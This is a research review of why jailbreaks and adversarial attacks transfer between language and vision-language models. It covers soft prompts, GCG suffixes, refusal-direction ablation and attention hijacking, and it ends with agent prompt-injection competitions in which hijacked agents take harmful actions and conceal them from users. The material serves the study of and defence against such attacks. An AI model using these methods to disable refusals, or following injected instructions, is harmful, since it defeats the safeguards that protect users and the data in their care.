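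This applies the gradient formula of Demontis and colleagues to activations instead of pixels. The target is as sensitive as the surrogate because $\tilde w$ has the same length as $w$. A direct attack would therefore work equally well on either model, and only the alignment between the two is missing.

If the rotation is random, $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the target the wrong way. Its average size is approximately

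$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 16 dimensions, about 20% of the effect carries over. With 4,096, a common width for language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the figure is 1.2%. Large values are extremely rare at that width. The bound that Gupta and colleagues prove,

$$\Pr\big(|R|\ge t\big)\le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2},$$

puts the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect below three in a billion.

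Averaging gradients over more surrogate models would not help in this case. If every model has its own random rotation, the surrogates' gradients share no component with the target's, so their average is as poorly aligned with the target's gradient as any single surrogate's gradient is.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Using some of the networks as surrogates, they optimized a single perturbation to make them classify 20 images of one class as another, applying it either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers. Pixel attacks worked about as well on the other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly worse. Activation attacks worked on the surrogates but mostly failed on the other networks, with occasional partial success at the earliest layer, where the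 networks had perhaps diverged least.

Using three, five or seven surrogates instead of one made no apparent difference to transfer, as the theorem would predict for attacks on activations. A larger perturbation budget strengthened the attack on the surrogate but did not improve transfer.

The networks had the same architecture and training data, but the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so activation 12 might respond to fur in one network and to sky in another. An attack on one layer can therefore fail on the same layer of another network.

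The large budgets in this experiment may exaggerate the contrast. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget, 0.25, is about eight times the 8/255 used in many other studies. A perturbation of that size can contain visible features of the new class, which any good classifier would recognize. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that attacks on activations also failed to transfer between ImageNet classifiers.

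For language models, the internal attack was a soft prompt, a sequence of 80 vectors that the attacker places before the embedded request. Unlike words, these vectors can take any value. Gupta and colleagues tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in three groups, because a soft prompt only fits a model of the same width:

| Width | Models |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | Qwen3-1.7B and a 1B Llama |
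| 4,096 | Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and an 8B Llama |
| 5,120 | Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Nemo and Llama2-13B |

Each model was attacked five times, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 for being both helpful and harmful. Soft prompts optimized on one model mostly did not increase harmful answers from the others.

The soft prompt attacks were unstable, and some runs did much worse than others on the surrogate. But even the soft prompts that succeeded on the surrogate did not transfer, so instability can't fully explain the failure to transfer.

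Gupta and colleagues also did not run a matching test with text on these eight models. For comparison, they cite the suffixes that Zou and colleagues used against commercial chatbots in 2023. Since suffixes transfer erratically, a test on the same eight models might have shown a smaller gap.

### Fine-tuned variants of one model

The same kind of soft prompt did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps up to step 800, which gave 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other models as on the surrogate, even when the surrogate and the other model had been fine-tuned on different datasets.

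The copies' internal spaces lined up closely. On 100 ordinary text samples, the average cosine similarity between any two copies' activations was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights without rearranging its internal coordinates, so an internal direction probably has nearly the same meaning in the original and a variant.

An attacker usually can't insert vectors into a company's model, since a chat service accepts only text, images and similar inputs. Soft prompts are therefore useful mainly for studying why models share weaknesses. But the result suggests that a fine-tuned version of a public model still shares weaknesses with the original, at least after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

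### Why CKA is a poor guide to internal attacks

CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned copies, but it also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models, whose cosine similarity was close to zero. Other independent pairs scored around 0.4. Attackers and defenders therefore can't use a high CKA to predict whether a soft prompt will transfer.

This is because the rotation that defeats an internal attack doesn't change CKA. The two networks in the theorem have a CKA of 1 for any $Q$, even though the attack typically loses almost 99% of its effect at a width of 4,096.

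The high scores may not even show that the independent models arrange inputs alike, because Gröger and colleagues found that wide layers can score high by chance. If activations were independent random numbers, a layer of width $H$ tested on $n$ inputs would score roughly $H/(H+n)$, which is 0.98 for a width of 4,096 and 100 inputs. Real activations are less varied than random numbers, so their chance score is lower, but 0.99 is weak evidence of similarity without a correction.

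Gupta and colleagues' formula also leaves out the centering step, which subtracts the average activation. Suppose each activation is a vector of length 10 that is the same for every input, plus a perpendicular vector of length 1 that varies. The similarity between any two inputs then lies between 99 and 101. Two unrelated models with this property have almost identical tables of similarities, so their score is close to 1.

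Two models whose internal representations differ only by a rotation can respond identically to the same text jailbreak, so a similarity measure that depends on matching coordinates would wrongly show them as unrelated. Angell and colleagues used nearest-neighbor similarity, which ignores rotation, so it suits their study of text jailbreaks but not soft prompts. Even if large models converge on a shared arrangement of inputs, as the Platonic representation hypothesis proposes, attacks on internal representations would not transfer unless the models' coordinates also matched.

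### Are images inputs or internal perturbations?

Gupta and colleagues have to treat an image as an attack on internal representations to explain the results for image jailbreaks. They argue that text is the real data for a vision-language model and that an image is more like a perturbation of the model's activations, because each model's projector inserts the image in its own way.

The theorem doesn't support this interpretation. All the models receive the same pixels, and two networks that compute the same function respond identically to any input. If two vision-language models differed only by a rotation between the projector and the language model, with the language model rotated to match, the same altered image would jailbreak both. Since image jailbreaks fail to transfer, the models must compute different functions on those images, whereas the theorem assumes they compute the same function.

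Pixel attacks transferred between the ten ResNet18 classifiers even though their internals were mismatched. Mismatched internals alone therefore can't explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer.

There is better evidence that the projector in particular is responsible. Gupta and colleagues passed 100 CIFAR-10 images through pairs of vision-language models and compared the activations at several stages. No pair had similar activations just after the projector, but by the last layer, models built on the same language model had very similar ones. The language model can evidently turn quite different input vectors for an ordinary image into similar activations. Training encourages this for ordinary images, but not for images designed to cause a jailbreak.

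They also bypassed the encoder and projector by optimizing the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer, which suggests that the projector is the obstacle. But when two models are built on the same language model, this is much like transferring a soft prompt between fine-tuned variants, so failure would be surprising.

For contrast, Gupta and colleagues optimized text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested each suffix on 14 others, without any image. Given the same suffix, some models gave harmful answers every time and others never did. The suffixes seemed to transfer best between models with the same language model, and the choice of vision encoder made little or no difference.

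With no image present, this was in effect a test of the language models. The 16 vision-language models were built on only a few language model families, so the 14 targets were not independent. Adding vision can also undo some of a language model's safety training, which may have made the targets easier to attack. The comparison is still informative for vision-language models that share a language model, because text suffixes often transferred between them while the images of Schaeffer and colleagues did not.

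*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* attributes the transfer of text jailbreaks to text entering through a shared, discrete tokenizer, but Chameleon is harder to explain this way. Chameleon turns images into discrete tokens too, and has no separate projector of the usual kind, so its image jailbreaks should transfer better than they do. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models represent images too differently, but they didn't test this. Text jailbreaks can also transfer between language models from different developers, even though those models don't share a tokenizer.

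Real networks also differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. A more direct test would be to find the rotation that best matches two models' activations on ordinary inputs, apply it to an attack prepared on one model, and try the rotated attack on the other. If it worked, orientation would be the main obstacle to transfer. If it failed, the models would have to differ in what they represent or in how they use it.

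The soft prompts, like images, give an optimizer far more freedom than a text suffix does. With 4,096 numbers per vector, a prompt of 80 vectors has 327,680 adjustable numbers, while a typical suffix has about 20 tokens. An optimizer could use either an image or a soft prompt to fit the surrogate's peculiarities, which near-identical models would share. The experiments with language models are therefore consistent with both explanations.

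Gupta and colleagues suggest that randomly permuting a model's weights might defend against attacks. Permuting them consistently would change the model's internal coordinates, so a soft prompt crafted on another copy would stop working. But the model would still give the same output for every input, so the permutation would not stop altered text or images, which are what an outside attacker can send.

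### Image jailbreaks that transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, attribute poor transfer to overfitting to the surrogate. They limited how far the image could exploit fine details and rewarded answers for having the right meaning rather than the exact wording. An image optimized this way on just one surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, transferred to several other open models.

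The attack also rewords the request, so the fair comparison is with the reworded request alone. The table gives success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

| Target | SafeBench, text alone | SafeBench, with image | AdvBench, text alone | AdvBench, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 51% | 73% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12% | 60% | 0.4% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 8% | 66% | 2% | 30% |
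| LLaVA-1.6 | 92% | 88% | 91% | 93% |

LLaVA complied with nearly every request even without the image, so the image could add little. GLM answered 46% of the SafeBench requests in their original wording but fewer after they were reworded, and much of the image's apparent effect there comes from reversing that drop. On AdvBench, GLM answered only 2% with either wording, so the rewording does not explain the rise to 30% with the image.

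When Cui and colleagues removed the constraints on the image, the attack still succeeded on 63% of AdvBench requests to the surrogate, but on only 2% to Qwen2.5-VL and 9% to GLM. An older method succeeded on 70% of requests to the surrogate but averaged 5% on five other models, about the same as plain requests. Schaeffer and colleagues reported similar failures.

The targets and their projectors were the same with and without the constraints, so mismatched projectors don't block every image jailbreak. Excess freedom in the optimization explains much of the earlier failure. The two explanations may overlap, since an unconstrained optimizer can find perturbations that work through only one model's projector. The constrained images contained shapes resembling letters, and Cui and colleagues suggest that models trained to read text in pictures all respond to such shapes.

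Attacks also transferred better from a 7-billion-parameter surrogate than from a 2-billion-parameter one, and they generally worked less well on larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL. These comparisons cover only Qwen models, so they don't show whether larger targets are more resistant in general.

The attack was less effective on commercial models. The average success rate across GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 20% without the attack to 32% with it. Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant, with its rate rising from 6% to 16%. All three are small models that their developers have since replaced. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests. They also did not test the reworded text alone on these models, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the image.

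### Images that change what a model sees

Other image attacks transfer to commercial models much more reliably. The attacks in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made proprietary models misread images in ways the attacker chose. This seems to contradict the claim that images behave like internal attacks. Gupta and colleagues reply that their explanation concerns universal attacks, which have to make a model comply with any harmful request, while Hu and colleagues studied targeted ones.

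Universality may not be the decisive difference. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes perturbations that work on images not used to create them and that also transfer to commercial models. On such images, the method beat the best earlier one by 23.7 percentage points against GPT-4o and 19.9 against Gemini 2.0. But "universal" has a narrower meaning here, because the perturbation works on many images but only changes what the model recognizes in them.

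A more important difference is probably what counts as success. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the target writes a caption for the altered image and another for the picture the attacker wants it to resemble. The attack succeeds if a judge model rates the captions' similarity above 0.5, even if the target breaks no safety rule.

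Current models are still vulnerable to this. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% against three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The strongest earlier method averaged about 45% on the same models.

These attacks can succeed even if the models' coordinates don't match. Their surrogates are often versions of CLIP, and an image altered to be closer to what CLIP recognizes as a dog is probably also closer to what other encoders recognize as a dog, because they were trained on similar pictures. Each model's projector then passes "dog" on to its language model, as it is trained to do. The work of Hu and colleagues is therefore compatible with the finding that image jailbreaks rarely transfer, but it rules out the broader claim that projectors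 protect models from altered images.

The encoder still seems to make some difference. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested altered images meant to get an AI agent past a price limit. The images succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. Against GPT-4o, attacks crafted on one surrogate succeeded 13% or 16% of the time and attacks crafted on two together succeeded 41% of the time, but adding two more surrogates raised the rate only to 45%. The paper presents the encoder comparison as preliminary. If it holds up, a company could gain some protection by using an encoder unlike the public ones, until attackers add a similar encoder to their surrogates.

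## Measurements of activations inside attacked language models

Researchers with access to a model's weights can record how its activations change under attack. Most of these measurements concern one direction in activation space that largely controls whether the model refuses.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. To compute it, they run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and subtract one average activation from the other:

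$$v = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

The activations $a$ all come from the same layer and token position, near the end of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues try many layers and positions and keep the direction with the strongest effect on refusal.

They test that effect with two interventions. Adding $v$ to the activations on a harmless prompt makes the model refuse. Removing the component along $v$ makes it answer harmful prompts. At every layer and token, this second intervention, called ablation, replaces the activation $h$ with

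$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

If $v=(2,0)$ and $h=(6,1)$, for example, then $h'=(0,1)$. AnchorRep's refusal term relies on the same effect when it moves activations toward refusal.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablation on 12 small models. On average, the share of plain harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose from 26% to 94%. Removing a random direction from three of the models changed this share by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the effect is specific to the refusal direction.

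### Which suffixes work on other requests

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) asked whether movement relative to this direction predicts transfer. For each of four models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. Nearly all their data therefore concern transfer between requests on the same model.

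They tested four predictors. Here $a_p$ is the activation on request $p$ alone, $a_{p,s}$ is the activation with suffix $s$ added, $E$ is an embedding of a request's meaning, and $\perp$ marks the part of an activation perpendicular to $v$.

| Predictor | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Request similarity | How alike the new request $p'$ is to the one used to find the suffix | $\cos(E(p),E(p'))$ |
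| Refusal connectivity | How strongly the bare request activates the refusal direction | $a_p\cdot v$ |
| Suffix push | How far the suffix moves the activation against that direction | $a_p\cdot v-a_{p,s}\cdot v$ |
| Orthogonal shift | How far the suffix moves the activation sideways | $\lVert a_{p,s}^{\perp}-a_p^{\perp}\rVert$ |

Suppose $v=(1,0)$ and a suffix moves the activation from $(5,1)$ to $(2,5)$. The refusal connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

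Ball, Hasrati and colleagues fitted mixed-effects logistic regressions, which account for some requests being easy to jailbreak with any suffix and some suffixes being strong on any request. A coefficient of $\beta$ means that raising the predictor by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^\beta$. The table gives results for request similarity alone, measured with the model's own embeddings, and for the other three predictors together.

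| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request similarity | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Variance it explains | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance the three explain | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

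Similarity between requests, measured with embeddings from a separate model, explained less than 1% of the variance in every case. This fits Meade and colleagues' finding that suffixes also work on requests about quite different subjects.

The push matters far more. With the other predictors at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and 3 on Llama 3.2. The three most successful suffixes on each model greatly reduced the activation's alignment with the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it.

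On its own, refusal connectivity had a significant effect only on Vicuna, but it became a significant obstacle on Qwen and Llama 2 once the regression also included how far the suffix pushed the request away from refusal. If two requests start at 5 and 8 and a suffix pushes each down by 4, they end at 1 and 4, so the second stays closer to refusal. But if suffixes tend to push the second request further, its higher starting point gives little protection.

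Part of Vicuna's large coefficient may have nothing to do with suffixes, because Vicuna answers some of the 100 requests without any suffix and the regressions include those requests.

The evidence on orthogonal shifts is inconsistent. When shift size was the only predictor in the regression, larger shifts were associated with more success on all four models. When the regression included the other predictors, that association became negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. On Qwen, larger shifts were associated with more success for suffixes with a weak push but less success for those with a strong push.

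These regressions are better at describing how successful suffixes work than at predicting which targets will resist. Measuring the push requires running the suffix on the target, and the reply would already show whether the attack worked. Because the direction controls refusal, we would also expect any attack that prevents refusal to reduce the activation along it. The predictors explain least for Llama 3.2, on which suffixes seldom worked.

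### Transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested transfer between one pair of models, Qwen and Llama 3.2, with 9,900 combinations of suffix and request in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2.

For attacks on Qwen, the coefficients resembled those within Qwen: 1.34 for the push, −1.26 for refusal connectivity and 0.53 for the orthogonal shift. Together, the predictors explained 35% of the variance. In the other direction, too few attacks succeeded for any coefficient to be significant.

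The asymmetry could arise simply because Qwen is easier to attack than Llama 3.2. Of the four models, Qwen was the easiest to attack with suffixes crafted on itself, while Llama 3.2 resisted most of the suffixes crafted on it. Suffixes that get past a resistant model may also be stronger in general, but testing this would require trying both models' suffixes on a third model. Meade and colleagues found no consistent transfer from preference-optimized surrogates, so a resistant surrogate doesn't always produce better attacks.

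Both models' developers used supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, so the mere presence of preference optimization can't explain why Llama 3.2 was harder to attack. Greater size can't explain it either, because Llama 3.2 had a third as many parameters as the other model.

### How a suffix crowds out the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced how jailbreak suffixes influence a model as it begins its reply. Chat models place a few fixed template tokens between the user's message and the reply. These tokens draw on both the request and the suffix through attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens.

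Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens. Nearly all of them failed, whereas blocking attention from the suffix to other tokens only occasionally made them fail. They also copied the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, and the failed attack then succeeded in most of 300 pairs.

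To measure a suffix's influence, they split the attention output $Y$ at the last template token into contributions from different parts of the prompt. If $Y_s$ is the suffix's contribution, its share is

$$D_s=\frac{Y_s\cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

For example, if the suffix contributes $(3,1)$ and everything else contributes $(1,-1)$, the total is $(4,0)$ and the suffix's share is 0.75. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful request contributed unusually little. This may be how GCG suffixes produce the push that Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured.

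Suffixes with a larger share also worked on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. The correlation persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that the model refused, so the larger share isn't just a by-product of success.

They used this finding to build a defense that needs no training. It weakens the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens, reducing each to a tenth of its strength.

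| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in general knowledge score (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points |

This is direct evidence that limiting a suffix's influence on the last tokens makes a model more resistant. But the test used existing suffixes, and an attacker who optimized new ones against the defended model might do better. The defense may also help less against handwritten jailbreaks, which do not dominate attention in the same way.

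### Mechanisms common to different jailbreaks

Jailbreaks that look nothing alike can change a model's activations in similar ways. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied 26 types of jailbreak, from role-play to GCG suffixes, on seven models. For each type that worked on a model, they averaged the change it caused in the activations to get a "jailbreak vector". In the four more vulnerable models, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.49 to 0.66.

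They then subtracted the vectors from the model's activations while it processed jailbreaks that had succeeded before, including some of other types. The table shows the average share of these jailbreaks that still succeeded. For the last column, they first removed the part of each vector that lies along a harmfulness direction, which they computed much like the refusal direction.

| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness part |
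|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT-7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 3% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57% | 14% | 35% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak could therefore stop other types, and on most models much of this effect depended on the harmfulness direction. MPT is a clear exception. The results for the three Llama models are less certain because they come from 37 to 50 attempts and two or three types of jailbreak. The last figures for Llama 3 and Llama 3.2 are also identical, including the standard deviation, so one set is probably wrong.

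Subtracting the vectors also lowered Qwen's MMLU score by up to 16 points, so some of its near-perfect resistance may come from a general loss of ability.

A shared mechanism would help explain why some targets resist many kinds of attack and others resist few, but it does not make all jailbreaks equally effective. Distractor questions and requests for poems were among the jailbreak types that most reduced activation along the harmfulness direction, yet they were not the most successful.

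In *JailbreakScope*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, He, Wang and colleagues tested seven jailbreak strategies on five Llama and Vicuna models. They found that a few attention heads (separate units within each attention layer) contributed most to whether a model refused or complied. They also trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. The more a jailbreak shifted the key heads toward compliance, the more its activations resembled those of a harmless prompt, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

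He et al. conclude that every strategy suppresses the refusal components and strengthens those that favor compliance, but their figures for Llama-2-7B suggest that the strategies differ. DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fiction, reduced the main refusal head's activity to 10% of its usual level on harmful requests. GCG left that head at 100% but raised the compliance head from about zero to 98% of its usual level on harmless requests. The classifiers at the last layers still labeled some successful attacks as harmful, and some replies began with a refusal before giving the harmful answer.

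The most important attention heads were in the same positions in Llama 2 and its descendant Vicuna, but Llama2-7B-Chat resisted suffixes crafted on Vicuna in Meade and colleagues' tests. Two models can evidently use the same components to refuse and still differ greatly in how well they resist attacks.

### How a resistant target might differ

A resistant model's activations may start further along the refusal direction, so a suffix has to push them further. The regressions give this limited support, since refusal connectivity alone had no significant effect on three of the four models. But the regressions compare requests within a model, so a difference between models could still matter. Raw distances are hard to compare across models because each has its own activation scale and refusal threshold. A fairer measure would be the push needed to make each model comply.

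The evidence is better that a resistant model's activations move less under attack. In regressions within each model, suffixes that pushed the activations further succeeded more often on every model. Ben-Tov and colleagues also made models more resistant by weakening the links through which suffixes act. A direct comparison would require running the same suffixes on a resistant and a vulnerable model and measuring what fraction of the distance to compliance each model's activations cover.

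A third possibility is that refusal in a resistant model depends on more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them had much the same effect on behavior. *Minionese* (2026) describes two related findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues identified families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a harmful request as harmful.

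These extra directions do not necessarily act as backups. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that removing one direction was enough to disable refusal in four models. All six types of jailbreak they tested also reduced activation along that direction, by as much as 83%.

They therefore trained models to have real backups. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it from the activations, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction, removes both, and repeats. Across the six types of jailbreak, the average success rate fell to 1.6%, and the trained models still complied with an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts.

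Redundancy can thus make a model resistant, but existing resistant models, such as Llama 2, may be resistant for other reasons. The repeated refusal training might also have helped in ways other than adding redundancy. Training another copy for as long without removing any directions would show how much the redundancy contributes.

### Comparisons between separately trained models

Little of this evidence concerns transfer between models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues analyzed almost four million combinations within models and fewer than 20,000 between models. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied transfer between requests, and Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery applied each jailbreak vector to the model it came from.

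Chang and colleagues compared models directly, starting with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 datasets with three random seeds each. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training examples in a different order. They then sent 3,212 existing jailbreak prompts to all 150 models and measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. The table shows how closely pairs of models agreed, after a correction for sampling noise.

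| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that reliably break one model and also reliably break the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten. A new pretraining run caused most of the loss of agreement, and also changing the data made little further difference. Even models from repeated runs with the same seed agreed only slightly more than models from different seeds, because small differences in computation accumulate during training.

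The training data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often a model broke (a substantial target effect) but had only a small effect on which prompts broke it (the pair effect). The 25 datasets may overlap, however, so more distinct data could have a larger effect.

The strongest attacks still carried over well. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run, and 92% as often if the data also differed. But the best of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from separate runs, compared with 67% of pairs that shared a pretrained model. An attacker who can try only one template may therefore choose badly if they pick it by testing on a surrogate.

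These figures count all replies that aren't refusals, including useless ones, and the automatic judge missed many refusals. An audit suggested that the average rate was about 28%, not the judge's 53%. The models are also small. Chang and colleagues did not optimize the prompts on any of them, so optimized suffixes might transfer less well.

Chang and colleagues also compared the refusal directions of models from separate runs. The directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.03, and removing one model's direction from another had almost no effect. They then found the rotation that best matched one model's activations to the other's on other prompts, and applied it to the first model's refusal direction. Removing the rotated direction from the second model had, on average, 90% of the effect of removing that model's own direction, compared with 4% for a mismatched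 control rotation. This result may depend partly on the template tokens, which made up about half of the data used to find the rotation.

Separately trained models can therefore have nearly the same refusal mechanism in different coordinates. But the theorem of Gupta and colleagues implies that if the models differed only by a rotation, the same jailbreaks would break them equally often. The remaining differences may lie in how each model turns an unusual prompt into activation along its refusal direction.

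## Red-teaming competitions and tests of AI agents

A jailbreak usually comes from the model's own user. An AI agent, which can read files, send email or run code on a user's behalf, can also be attacked by other people. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read during a task, such as an email or a web page. For example, a user might ask for a summary of their inbox when one message contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the past month's messages to an outside address.

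Agents are vulnerable to injected instructions because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, with only markers to separate the user's request from an email that a tool fetched. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help much, because the injected action can be something the user might well ask for, such as forwarding messages. The model has to detect that the instruction came from someone other than the user.

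### The Gray Swan competition

In March 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the results of a public competition to hijack 13 leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and government institutes in the UK and US contributed to the design or commented on the results. The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

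The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants found at least one successful attack on every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it to the user. A program checked the action, and a judge model checked the reply. About 16% of attempts on Gemini triggered the action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply. That share was 24% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 42% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The overall success rates were 0.5% for Opus and 1.3% for Haiku. Dividing these rates by the shares that passed the reply check implies that about 2%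 of attempts made Opus take the action, compared with 3% for Haiku. The two models therefore differ less in how easily they are hijacked than their overall success rates suggest, because Opus also revealed the attack more often.

An earlier competition had a similar overall success rate. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reported that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred to other models.

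### Replaying the attacks on other models

After the 2026 competition, the organizers took 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine per model and scenario, and replayed each one once on all 13 models and two others. Models that can't read images skipped the attacks that needed them. The table groups the attacks by the model they originally worked on.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
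|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten a robust model worked on nearly every model, while those that had beaten a vulnerable model worked mostly on other vulnerable models. The organizers suggest that the first kind exploits more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for jailbreaks. Prompts developed on a 70-billion-parameter model had a 92% success rate on an 8-billion-parameter one, with four tries each, but prompts transferred much less well toward the larger model. Optimized suffixes also transferred better from Llama 3.2 to the more vulnerable Qwen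 than in the other direction.

The asymmetry by itself is weak evidence for the organizers' explanation, because it follows from the difference in robustness. If $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the shares of a common pool of attacks that beat models $A$ and $B$, then

$$\frac{P(B\mid A)}{P(A\mid B)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}.$$

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 attacks, 50 beat a robust model and 850 beat a vulnerable one. If 40 attacks beat both, 80% of the attacks that beat the robust model transfer to the vulnerable one, and 4.7% transfer the other way. If only four beat both, the figures are 8% and 0.47%. The first rate is 17 times the second in both cases because 850 is 17 times 50.

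The level of transfer is more informative than the asymmetry. If success on one model were unrelated to success on another, attacks that worked on the robust model would succeed on the vulnerable one only 8.5% of the time in this example. Attacks that worked on Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model, so the models share weaknesses.

Much of the variation in the matrix comes from differences between targets. Across all the attacks, success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus to 53% on Qwen3 VL, with Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%. The Opus figure includes the attacks that had already succeeded against Opus. Without them, it would be at most about 1.7%.

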